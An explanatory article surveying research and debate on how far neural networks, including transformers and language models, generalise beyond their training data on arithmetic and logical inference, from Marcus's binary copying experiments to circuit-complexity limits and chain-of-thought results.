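# How far neural networks generalise beyond their training data in arithmetic and logical inference

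## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained system to give correct outputs for inputs that were not among its training examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers supply examples of inputs with the right outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network reproduces those outputs, without anyone writing in the rule for the task. The trained network often works very well on inputs similar to its examples. In arithmetic and logic, people want it to work on dissimilar inputs too, because a sum such as 48,213 + 9,977 has one right answer whether or not it was in the training data. Networks that add short numbers almost perfectly can fail on slightly longer ones, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about why this happens and whether better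 designs or better training can fix it.

### Fitting a network to examples

*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a network computes its output and how it is trained. The network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a fixed function such as 1/(1 + e^−z). Training starts from m pairs of an input x and a correct output y, together with a loss, which is a single number measuring how wrong the network f is on those pairs. A common choice is C = (1/2m) Σ ‖y − f(x)‖². Training computes the slope of C with respect to every weight w and moves each weight a small step downhill, w → w − ε ∂C/∂w, repeating until the weights settle. This procedure uses only the m pairs, so it does not guarantee that the network will be right about new inputs.

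The statistical guarantee of generalisation requires new inputs to come from the training distribution, which is the range and mix of inputs from which the training examples came. Inputs like these are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. When the requirement is met, the average loss on n sampled examples is close to the average loss over the whole distribution, and for any fixed setting of the weights the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n, as György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. The field's standard test relies on this reasoning. Researchers set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest, and report the score on the held-out part.

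A held-out score of this kind is good evidence of how a network performs on in-distribution inputs, but by itself it is no evidence of how the network performs on other inputs. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers that test generalisation in language processing. They write that the random split was the usual test for decades, and that by 2019 networks had reached or passed human scores on many tasks. Many studies then found that networks with top scores failed on longer sentences, new combinations of words, or text from another source.

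Different rules can agree on almost every input that anyone is likely to sample. György and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an example with two rules that compare a pair of whole numbers, each written with m binary digits. One rule outputs 1 when the left number is greater than the right, and the other outputs 1 when the left number is greater than *or equal to* the right. The rules disagree only on ties, which occur with probability 2^−m if all inputs are equally likely. For 50-digit binary numbers, that is about one input in a quadrillion. A network that had learned the wrong rule would score 100% on any held-out set its developers could realistically collect, yet it would be wrong on every tie. More training data of the same sort hardly helps. György and colleagues prove that no learner can reliably tell the two rules apart from random samples until it has received on the order of 2^m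 of them.

Statistical learning aims for a small average loss under some distribution. Exact learning, an idea from the computer scientist Dana Angluin's 1988 work, aims for correctness on every input in a stated set, so the loss that counts is the worst one on any of those inputs. People ordinarily expect this exactness of addition and of proofs.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one a network learns. This is called inductive bias, and it covers whatever leads a learner to one of these rules rather than another. The layout of the network, the starting weights and the details of the training procedure all contribute. Much of the dispute over neural networks and reasoning is about whether their inductive bias favours the rules people have in mind.

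### Range, length and recombination

Whether a test counts as out-of-distribution depends on which aspects of the data one compares, as *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) points out. For arithmetic and logic, these are usually the size of the numbers, the length of the input, or the way familiar parts are combined.

Range generalisation means giving correct outputs for numerical values larger or smaller than any in training. For example, a network trained to double numbers between 0 and 100 might be tested on 5,000. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025) call this value generalisation in *Tropical Attention*. In arithmetic, they regard success at it as the clearest sign that a network has learned the rule rather than a lookup table.

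Length generalisation means giving correct outputs for inputs with more symbols than any in training. For example, a network trained to find the largest number in a list of eight could be tested on a list of a thousand whose entries come from the same range as in training.

Systematic generalisation, which many papers call compositional generalisation, means handling new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a small example with letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes NCCY and then CCYN. A network trained on APPL is then tested on PALP, which has the same letters in a new order, and the right answer is NYCC. The paper puts the test input APPY in a separate class because one of its parts, the letter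 Y, is not in the training input.

Papers differ in how strictly they define success, which matters when comparing their claims. Hashemi and colleagues count a network as generalising if its loss on the new distribution is comparable to its loss on the old one. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024) requires zero error.

A large number can be out of range because of its size or because of its number of digits, depending on how the network reads it. If the network reads 5,000 as a single quantity, the input is fifty times larger than any value in training, and success depends on how the fitted function behaves that far out. If the network reads 5,000 as a string of digits, each symbol is familiar, but there are more of them than in training. Fujisawa and Kanai (2022), in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, define extrapolation by the length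 of the string, so after training on N-digit integers, any integer with N + 1 digits or more counts. Size and length usually increase together, but not always. For a network trained on numbers up to 500, 999 is out of range in size but not in length, while writing 7 as 007 makes it longer without changing its size.

### How a language model reads a sum

Today's language models take in numbers as text. A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text it receives. Tokens can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and a typical vocabulary holds around 100,000 of them. One token may hold one digit or several. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into that model. It therefore reads 1234 as 123 and 4, but 12345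 as 123 and 45, so which token contains the tens digit depends on the number's length.

The way a model groups digits into tokens can decide whether its answer is right. *Tokenization counts* (2024) compared the usual left-to-right grouping with a right-to-left grouping, imposed by putting a comma after every three digits from the right. With eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on the same sums rose from 75.6% with left-to-right grouping to 97.8% with right-to-left. These figures are out of date because they come from models of early 2024, but work on arithmetic repeatedly finds the same sensitivity to how digits are grouped.

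*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models. Its central operation is attention. For each position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a query and softmax produces the weights. To write the hundreds digit of a sum, a transformer has to give weight to the hundreds digits of the two numbers being added and to a position that carries information about the columns to their right.

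Attention computes a weighted sum, which is the same whatever the order of its terms, so attention alone cannot distinguish 12 from 21. Transformers therefore need a position encoding, a signal that marks where each token stands in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's list of numbers. They also tried position signals that the network learns in training and found nearly identical results on translation. They kept the waves on the guess that these "may" extend to sequences longer than those in training. Learned signals are more clearly limited, because the network stores one entry per position up to some maximum, and if no training text reaches position 40, training never adjusts entry 40.

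Chain of thought means having a language model write intermediate steps before its answer. A model produces one token at a time and reads the tokens it has already written before producing the next, so when it does arithmetic column by column, it can write down each column's result and use it in the next. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers the technique under prompting, the wording of requests to a model. Developers also train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results.

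### Rules without exceptions

What counts as a cat in a photograph depends entirely on what people call a cat. György and colleagues grant that nobody can expect a network to be right about every conceivable input in such a case, since only the data define the task. Addition and logical inference, however, follow rules that hold for every instance, including the ones nobody has written down. If all A are B, and this thing is an A, then this thing is a B, whatever A and B may be. Fujisawa and Kanai accordingly define a logical task as one in which the inputs and outputs consist of symbols, a finite number of rules governs the symbols, every example obeys the rules without exception, and an algorithm that uses the rules determines the output. Such rules are also small, as column addition shows.

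To add two numbers by hand, we start from the right and add the two digits in each column plus the carry, which is 0 or 1. We write down the last digit of the total and carry 1 to the next column if the total is 10 or more. For 478 + 256, the units give 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. The tens give 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The hundreds give 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 734.

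The digits a and b can each take 10 values and the carry c can take 2, so the table has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 local cases. These are enough to add any two numbers of any length, including numbers with 1,000 digits. The rightmost column always starts with a carry of 0, so the table gives its digit and its outgoing carry. That carry completes the input for the next column, and the process repeats up to the leftmost column, where any leftover carry becomes the front digit of the sum.

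There are 10,000 two-digit sums, from 00 + 00 to 99 + 99. In their tens column, every pair of digits occurs both with and without a carry from the units column. A learner trained on all 10,000 has therefore seen every combination of digits and carry that can occur in any column of a longer sum.

### Why a learner with all 200 cases can still fail

Besides using the addition table, someone adding two numbers has to line up the digits, start from the right, pass each carry to the left, and stop in the right place. A network that fits every two-digit sum may have learned this procedure, or it may have learned a rule that fails on longer numbers. For example, the hundreds digit of a two-digit sum is always 0 or 1 and always equals the carry out of the tens column. A rule that writes this carry as the hundreds digit therefore fits all 10,000 examples, but on 201 + 760 it gives 0 instead of 9.

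Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, ran this experiment on very small transformers. After training on every two-digit sum, in the form 49+07=056, a network got 92% of them right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The quantities and the digit pairs to be added were the same, but the digits were in different positions. When training included both layouts, the trouble with the hundreds digit appeared. On genuine three-digit sums, the networks scored the carry higher than the correct digit. A random held-out test would have missed all of these failures. Shintani shows that a simple program that only looks up local cases gets a perfect score on such a test, but fails when the test sums need kinds of carrying that the training sums lacked. These networks have only a single layer,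 so the results can't be assumed to hold for large models, but they do show that covering every local case in training does not guarantee that a network learns the general procedure.

### Missing rules and misapplied rules

A network can get a long sum wrong in two ways. It may not have learned the rule for addition, and instead compute something that agrees with addition on the training distribution but differs elsewhere, such as in the carry in the hundreds place. Or it may have learned the rule but occasionally get a step wrong. We can often tell which has happened from many wrong answers, but not from one.

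If a network has learned a substitute for the true rule, its errors should cluster on inputs where the two rules give different answers. Repeating a question should produce the same error, and accuracy may drop suddenly at the edge of the training distribution. If the network has learned the true rule but sometimes misapplies it, errors should be scattered, and accuracy should decline gradually as the number of steps grows. For example, if each column of a sum is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a ten-column sum is fully correct about 90% of the time and a hundred-column sum about 37% of the time. The chance of a fully correct result falls as more steps must all succeed, an effect called compounding error. Repeating the calculation and comparing answers can catch an occasional slip, but it does little for a network whose rule is wrong, because the repeats will tend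 to produce the same mistake.

Researchers do not always distinguish between a network that lacks a rule and one that misapplies it. Hupkes and colleagues describe a line of studies that take any failure to generalise as proof that the network did not learn the task as intended. That conclusion is fair when the rule is missing but too quick when the rule is misapplied, just as a slip on the fortieth line of a ledger is poor evidence that a bookkeeper cannot add.

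Some networks fall in between, with most of the procedure but a consistent fault in one part of it. Shintani later repaired the small transformers in stages, using specially chosen training sums, until they got most three-digit answers right. Among the answers that were still wrong despite a correct front half, 95 to 97% had an error in the tens digit alone. These errors followed a pattern, though they looked like slips. The tens digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it produced one.

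## The case that trained networks do not learn universal rules

The argument that networks miss universal rules began as a dispute about the human mind. In the 1980s, psychologists known as connectionists were modelling thought with small trained networks instead of explicit rules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". If people learned sentences one at a time, as from a phrasebook, we would expect some to understand only one of the two, but we don't meet such people.

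Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John because the mind builds thoughts out of symbols, much as a grammar builds sentences out of words. The thought has a place for the lover and a place for the loved, and whatever can fill one place can fill the other. A designer could make a network that handles both sentences, but could just as easily make one that handles only the first, so connectionism does not explain why minds always handle both. If the designer adds structure that guarantees both, the result is, in their view, a symbol system built from network parts. The argument shows that nothing in the idea of a network requires it to handle both sentences, but it does not rule out that training could produce one that does.

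### Copying even and odd numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (1998) made the objection testable on networks. He quoted Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that having one thought "implies the ability to entertain thoughts with semantically related contents", and looked for the same ability in the use of rules. Told "if glork then frum" and then "glork", people infer "frum" without having met either word before. Marcus explained this by saying that people use variables, which are placeholders like the x in f(x) = x. A rule about x applies to any value of x, familiar or not. He objected to eliminative connectionism, the claim that networks can replace such rules in our account of the mind, but not to networks that implement the rules.

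Marcus describes each input as a list of features that are either on or off. An input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. He claims the standard networks of the time could sometimes generalise inside this space, but could not extend a rule such as "copy the input" outside it.

Marcus's best-known example is copying binary numbers. The training examples are even numbers, such as 01100 → 01100, and the test examples are odd. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so a final 1 lies outside the training space. The adults Marcus asked informally all expected 11111 to give 11111. He simulated the task with ten-digit numbers and a network of ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. The network learned to copy all 1,024 numbers when trained on all of them, but when trained only on the even numbers, it turned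 ten 1s into nine 1s followed by a 0. It still failed when he varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples.

The failure follows from the way training changes the weights. Take the five-digit version, and call the inputs x₁ to x₅, the hidden units h₁, h₂ and so on, the outputs y₁ to y₅ and the correct answers t₁ to t₅. On each example, the weight from input i to hidden unit k changes by

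ε × δₖ × xᵢ,

where ε is the step size and δₖ is the error signal that reaches hidden unit k. The last input x₅ is 0 in every training example, so the change is always ε × δₖ × 0 = 0. However long training goes on, the weights leading out of the last input keep their random starting values.

The weight from hidden unit k to output j changes by

ε × (tⱼ − yⱼ) × yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) × hₖ.

For the last output, t₅ is always 0 and y₅ lies between 0 and 1, so the error t₅ − y₅ is negative on every example. Each training step pushes y₅ closer to 0, until the unit outputs 0 for every input. The formula for the last output does not include the other outputs, so they can learn to copy perfectly without the fifth learning to do so. The outputs are connected only through the hidden layer, and in Marcus's simulations this was not enough for the fifth to learn to copy. When the network is given an odd number, the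 final 1 enters through weights that training never changed, and the fifth output unit has learned only to output 0.

Marcus calls it "a perfectly reasonable induction" for the network to copy the other digits and write 0 at the end, since no training example had a final 1. That rule fits the even binary numbers in the training set exactly as well as copying every digit does. He objects that people infer the second rule instead.

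To address the objection that the network had no chance to learn what the last digit means, Marcus first trained a network to copy all the ten-digit numbers, including odd ones, and then trained it to reverse even numbers. It did not extend reversal to the odd ones. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a four-digit network with an extra input that switches between two tasks. It learned to invert all 16 numbers, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1, and to copy those ending in 0, but it still failed to copy 1111. People, by contrast, readily turn SOC into COS after seeing WXH become HXW and HKX become XKH, even though S, O and C did not appear in the examples.

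Training on more examples of the same kind doesn't help a network learn a universal rule. Marcus argues that if each word has its own unit, a network could learn to complete "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth.

### Repairs, and whether they build the rule in

In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus rejects outright the claim that networks cannot represent rules. A network that joins each input digit to its own output digit with a weight of 1 copies every number, much like the copying circuit in a computer, but ordinary training on even numbers does not produce those weights. He also grants that the encoding matters. If a single unit holds the whole number as a quantity, one weight of 1 copies any number.

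Later researchers used this freedom to solve the task. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, started from a simple network with no hidden layer, which had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers. They found four changes that each brought the error below 0.0001:

- They wrote the digit 1 as the number 0 and the digit 0 as the number 1. The last input is then always 1 in training, so its weights do change. The network has no added constants, so the only way for it to produce a steady 1 at the last output is to copy the last input.
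- They required the table of weights to be orthogonal, which means that it preserves lengths and angles. Once the network copies the other four digits, this leaves only 1 or −1 as the weight for the last digit, and taking absolute values at the output removes the minus sign.
- They used convolution, a design from image recognition that applies the same small set of weights at every position.
- They converted the five digits into the single number they stand for and fitted a straight line.

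Mitchell and colleagues call the first change "at best a cheap hack" because it fails if more than one digit is constant in training, and they find the same weakness in the second. They think fitting a line is probably the only sensible solution in practice, but admit that this is cheating because it avoids the difficulty Marcus raised. That leaves convolution as the most interesting reply to Marcus.

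Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, isolated the effect of sharing weights by comparing two networks with five inputs and five outputs. The networks were identical except that one used the same weights at every digit position. Over 100 training runs each, both learned the even numbers perfectly. On the odd numbers, the ordinary network averaged 12% correct and the one with shared weights averaged 100%. The ordinary network's weights on the last digit stay at their random starting values, so its few correct answers are presumably luck. With shared weights, an error at the first digit changes the weights that the network also uses at the last digit, so the derivation above no longer applies.

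Marcus had already responded to a similar proposal. When a critic suggested passing the digits one by one through a single unit, he replied that this merely implements a symbolic program, "copy each bit until none are left". The same reply applies only partly to convolution, which builds in the assumption that every position works alike but leaves the network to learn what to do at each one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same design can learn to multiply by powers of 2, which in binary means shifting the digits along.

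People also bring an assumption of this kind to the task. Mitchell and Bowers imagine a version with different arbitrary symbols at each position and the output positions shuffled, so that !h\*7@ might become 8j?:y. Someone who had learned from such examples would have great trouble with an unseen symbol. So nobody learns copying from the even numbers alone, and the human answer depends on already knowing that a 1 is the same symbol in every position.

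Both sides accept that the network needs an inductive bias towards the right rule. Marcus also argues that only built-in machinery for manipulating symbols can provide it. That claim is hard to test if every network that succeeds counts as an implementation of such machinery, though Marcus does require an implementation to match the symbolic program in its intermediate states as well as its answers. For arithmetic, whether a network counts as symbolic matters less than whether its designer has to know the right assumption beforehand. We know it for column addition, since every column obeys the same table, but for reasoning in ordinary language it is much less clear what a designer should make the same everywhere.

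### A proof from symmetry

Marcus's derivation relied on simulations to show that the hidden layer did not help. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, replaced the simulations with a proof for a slightly different task. A learner is told that the words AA, GG, LL and MM are good and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people then say at once that YY is good and YZ is bad.

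Write D for the training data and L(D, w) for the rating that a learner trained on D gives to a word w. Let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z whenever they stand in second place and leaves everything else alone, so that τ turns YY into YZ. The theorem needs two conditions:

1. τ(D) = D. This holds because neither Y nor Z occurs in the training data.
2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). If we apply the swap to the training data and the test word alike, the rating stays the same.

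The proof is that L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY). The learner gives both words the same rating, so it gets at least one wrong.

Whether a network meets the second condition depends on its encoding and its training. Suppose each letter is a list of 26 numbers with a single 1 marking the letter, which is called one-hot encoding. A two-letter word is then a list of 52 numbers, and τ swaps the last two, which mark Y and Z in second place. A standard feedforward network first multiplies this list by its weights. If the starting weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, the weights for a second-place Y and a second-place Z follow the same distribution, and Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove that gradient descent introduces no systematic difference between them. The proof holds for any number of layers. Because the starting weights are random, the equality applies to the distribution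 of ratings. A single run may favour YY by chance, but there is no tendency to do so over many runs.

Other encodings can break the symmetry. If the codes for different letters share features, part of what the network learns about A and G can carry over to Y. Brugiapaglia and colleagues found partial generalisation in experiments with such codes.

They also extend the theorem to recurrent networks, which process each letter in turn with the same weights, but this looks wrong as a general claim. When the same weights turn each letter into a code, YY gives two identical codes and YZ gives two different ones, even before any training. A later layer that measures the distance between the codes can therefore distinguish the two words. The proof swaps the weights applied to the second letter but not those applied to the first, although they are the same weights. Transformers also look up every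 token in one shared table, and attention compares positions, so this theorem gives no reason to expect the same failure in them.

### Exact learning as the goal

Marcus now makes his case against language models. In an undated essay, *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, he recalls writing in 2012 that deep learning techniques "have no obvious ways of performing logical inferences", and he cites a review by researchers at Caltech and Stanford of reasoning failures in recent systems. A list of failures supports his view less strongly than the copying experiment does, because it shows that the models make mistakes but not whether they lack the rule or have it and sometimes misapply it.

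György and colleagues make a more precise argument, which concerns what a system needs for reliable deduction rather than Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about minds. They argue that researchers should aim for exact learning instead of good average performance. Random examples almost never distinguish "greater than" from "greater than or equal to", though a particular learner might still happen to favour the right rule from the start.

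A further theorem closes this gap for symmetric learners, by much the same reasoning as for YY and YZ. Swapping the two numbers in every comparison turns "left is at least as great as right" into "right is at least as great as left", and flipping every answer then turns this into "left is greater than right". A standard feedforward network initially treats all input positions alike and, with suitable starting weights, also treats the answers 0 and 1 alike. It therefore treats the two rules alike, and only training examples in which the two numbers are equal can separate them. György and colleagues state that a similar result applies to transformers.

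Part of this argument applies to any learner, including a person or a program that searches through symbolic rules, because no learner can choose between two rules using only examples on which they agree. The rest assumes a learner without useful preferences and examples drawn at random, and engineers can change both. György and colleagues studied a maximum-margin classifier, which draws the boundary between two answers as far as possible from the nearest examples. They show that for any rule that a single weighted sum of d binary inputs can express, this classifier can recover the rule exactly from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples. For two 50-digit binary numbers, that is 202 well-chosen examples, compared with roughly a quadrillion random ones. The researchers warn that a multilayer network would probably do badly with so few, and that finding such a set for a powerful learner may not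 be feasible.

They also tried changing the task. Each problem gave simple rules and facts, such as "if frail then grumpy" and "frail", and asked what is true. They trained a transformer on problems from one generating procedure and tested it on problems from another. When the training examples included the intermediate deductions, accuracy was 1.0 on the first kind of problem and 0.999 on the second, much better than when the model learned to answer directly. György and colleagues count the 0.999 as a failure of exactness, which it is by their definition. But this model failed far less often than the copying network, which routinely got the last digit of odd numbers wrong.

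György and colleagues accept that current methods might gradually remove the embarrassing mistakes, until models look logical for most practical purposes. They still think exactness matters, because even unlikely mistakes become a safety problem as people give these systems more power to act. Mistakes that are rare on one distribution of inputs can also be common on another. A rule that fails only on ties, for example, would often fail people in everyday use, because they frequently compare equal numbers, such as when they check a payment against an invoice.

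### Syllogisms, circles and spheres

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) make the broadest current claim in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*. Their test case is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion about three terms, such as "some lawyers are presidents; no presidents are scientists; therefore some lawyers are not scientists". Of the 256 forms, 24 are valid. They define symbolic-level reasoning as recognising every valid form and being able to construct a counterexample to every invalid one.

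Their positive example is the sphere neural network, which needs no training data. It represents each term as a circle or sphere, so that "all X are Y" means X lies inside Y, and "no X are Y" means the two are apart. To test an argument, it searches for an arrangement in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. In the example, that arrangement would put the lawyers entirely inside the scientists. But the lawyers overlap the presidents, so the presidents would also overlap the scientists, which would contradict the second premise. There is therefore no counterexample, and the argument is valid. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) reports correct verdicts on 32 valid and 32 invalid types of argument, in spaces of 2 to 10,000 dimensions. The designers supplied this rule, and a verdict of "valid" is reliable only if the search never misses a counterexample.

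Dong and colleagues give two reasons why training on data cannot reach the same level. One is that the data do not separate the valid forms. In pictures, "some X are Y" covers several arrangements of circles. In language, "all A are B" and "all B are C" support both "all A are C" and the weaker "some A are C". A language model's probabilities for the next word add up to 1, so, they argue, it cannot give both conclusions a probability of 1. This last argument fails because the limit applies to which word comes next. A model can accept both conclusions when asked about each separately, which is how Dong and colleagues ran their own test.

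The other reason is that a network trained to go straight from premises to conclusions faces conflicting demands. Recognising objects benefits from filling in parts that are not visible, whereas deduction requires adding nothing to the premises. This conflict appears in Euler Net, which takes premises as pictures of circles and sometimes answers as if there were circles that the pictures do not contain. The fault is specific to designs that interpret pictures and reason in one step.

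Their experiments support a narrower conclusion. Euler Net's accuracy fell from 99.8% on held-out pictures to 56% on randomly generated ones. Repeatedly adding its errors to the training data raised this to 97%, with perfect scores on 8 of the 24 valid forms. Since the inputs are images, some errors may come from misreading the circles rather than faulty inference. OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, judged all 256 forms correctly when the terms were long random strings, but gave a wrong explanation for 25 of them. With ordinary words, it judged 99.6% of the forms correctly, and both judged and explained 93.4% correctly.

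Dong and colleagues conclude from this that training cannot reach the symbolic level, because it stops once accuracy hits 100% and so can never correct the explanations. This argument holds only if training rewards nothing except the final verdict. Developers can also reward correct steps and add new problems when the old ones become too easy. The paper's title claims that data-driven learning *cannot reach* symbolic-level reasoning. The evidence does not establish this, though it is good support for the weaker claim at the end of the abstract, that more data and training time alone cannot *ensure* such reasoning.

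## The case that networks can learn general rules

Researchers who think networks can learn general rules claim that a network can represent variables, that a transformer can carry out the computations arithmetic and logic require, and that training sometimes finds a correct algorithm that nobody supplied. There is good evidence for each claim. But most of the mathematics supporting these claims proves only that some setting of the weights would perform a task, which is much easier than showing that training will find that setting.

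### Variables as lists of numbers

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the thought "John loves Mary" has a separate place for each person. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), where he worked out how a network can have such places too. He calls each place a role and its occupant a filler.

Each role is a list of numbers r, and each filler is a list of numbers f. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in f by every number in r. The result is a grid of products, the tensor product f ⊗ r. The network then adds the grids for all the bindings, so the whole structure is

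Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved is (1, 1). With a semicolon between the two rows of each grid, "John loves Mary" comes out as follows:

- John ⊗ lover = (1, 0; 2, 0)
- Mary ⊗ loved = (3, 3; 1, 1)
- Sum = (4, 3; 3, 1)

"Mary loves John" gives (3, 0; 1, 0) + (1, 1; 2, 2) = (4, 1; 3, 2), which is a different grid. Adding the two names without their roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

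To find the lover, we need a list u that gives 1 when we multiply it term by term with the lover role and add the results, and 0 when we do the same with the loved role. The list u = (1, −1) works, because 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Applying u to each row of the "John loves Mary" grid gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the lover is (1, 2), or John. The list for the loved role is (0, 1), which gives (3, 1), or Mary.

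The list u depends only on the roles. If we replace John with an unfamiliar name such as (5, −2), the grid becomes (8, 3; −1, 1), and the same u returns (5, −2) exactly. Marcus wanted this property from variables. Smolensky proves that recovery is exact whenever each role has a single filler and the role lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

The method has limitations. A network needs at least as many units as it has linearly independent roles. Reading out a filler with the role's own list instead of u is simpler, but it mixes the fillers together unless the role lists are at right angles. In the example, reading out the lover with (1, 0) returns (4, 3), which is John and Mary added together. Two sentences stored in one grid can also become confused. "John loves Mary" plus "Sue loves Bill" gives the same total as "John loves Bill" plus "Sue loves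 Mary", although a different choice of roles can prevent this.

Instead of tensor products, most networks of the time used a separate pool of units for each position. Smolensky points out in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that this sets a rigid limit on the number of positions. With tensor products, the network can keep adding roles, but the readings gradually become less accurate once there are more roles than the units can keep apart.

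Fodor and Pylyshyn would call Smolensky's construction a symbol system built from network parts, since the designer chose the roles. Smolensky expected networks to process the whole pattern at once, and did not want them to run symbolic rules one after another. His construction answers the claim that a list of numbers cannot hold a variable, but it does not show that training would produce anything similar. He wrote that the learning methods of his day did not seem powerful enough for a network to work out representations of sentences by itself.

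### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has the same number of layers regardless of input length. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer input requires more computation but no more sequential steps. This limits what the transformer can compute if it has to output the answer immediately after the question.

Complexity theorists describe the limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of threshold gates can solve it with a depth that stays fixed however long the input is, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

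*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers answering in one pass stay inside TC⁰ if they store numbers with about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens. The hardest operation in a layer is attention's weighted sum over all n positions, and a threshold circuit of fixed depth can add n such numbers. A fixed-depth circuit can therefore compute each layer, and a fixed number of layers still has a fixed total depth. The paper attributes the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at large scale, and suggests that any other design with the same advantage will probably have a similar limit.

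Ordinary addition is within TC⁰, even though carrying looks like a step-by-step process. A column receives a carry exactly when the digits in some column to its right add up to 10 or more and those in every column in between add up to at least 9. A circuit can check this for all columns at the same time. So the limits of TC⁰ don't explain why a transformer fails to add long numbers.

Other problems are probably outside it, such as tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps, or evaluating an arithmetic expression with nested brackets. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analysed the second problem, along with solving systems of linear equations, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They used arithmetic modulo a prime, where only the remainder after division by that prime counts, so that each number could be a single token. They proved that for any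 fixed number of layers, and any width that grows as a power of the input length, there is some length at which the transformer cannot get every expression right in one pass.

The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Nobody has proved this, but most specialists believe it. The theorem also covers only exact solutions, so it doesn't rule out a transformer that gets most long expressions right.

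### What written steps add

Chain of thought eases this limit because the layers run again on their earlier results each time the model processes the text it has generated. The longest chain of operations then grows with the length of the text. Feng and colleagues showed that a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate bracketed expressions if it rewrites the expression after each operation. Four layers are enough for linear equations. Their theorem shows that a suitable transformer exists for each maximum length, but not that one set of weights works at every length.

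*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a more general result using Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a control unit that moves along one or more tapes and reads and writes one symbol at a time. In the paper's construction, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the control unit's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. To read the current symbol on a tape, the transformer uses attention to add up the past moves, which gives the current position, and then to find the most recent token that recorded a write there. A computation of t steps therefore takes t tokens, plus the tokens for the answer.

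The table shows how the power of the transformer depends on the number of written steps for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with about log n of working memory |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide |
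| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, n. Many problems in arithmetic and logic can be solved in polynomial time, including working out what follows from a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". If the usual conjectures hold, no transformer can solve that problem for all inputs in one pass, or even with about log n written steps. It would need many more steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for that many is probably impractical.

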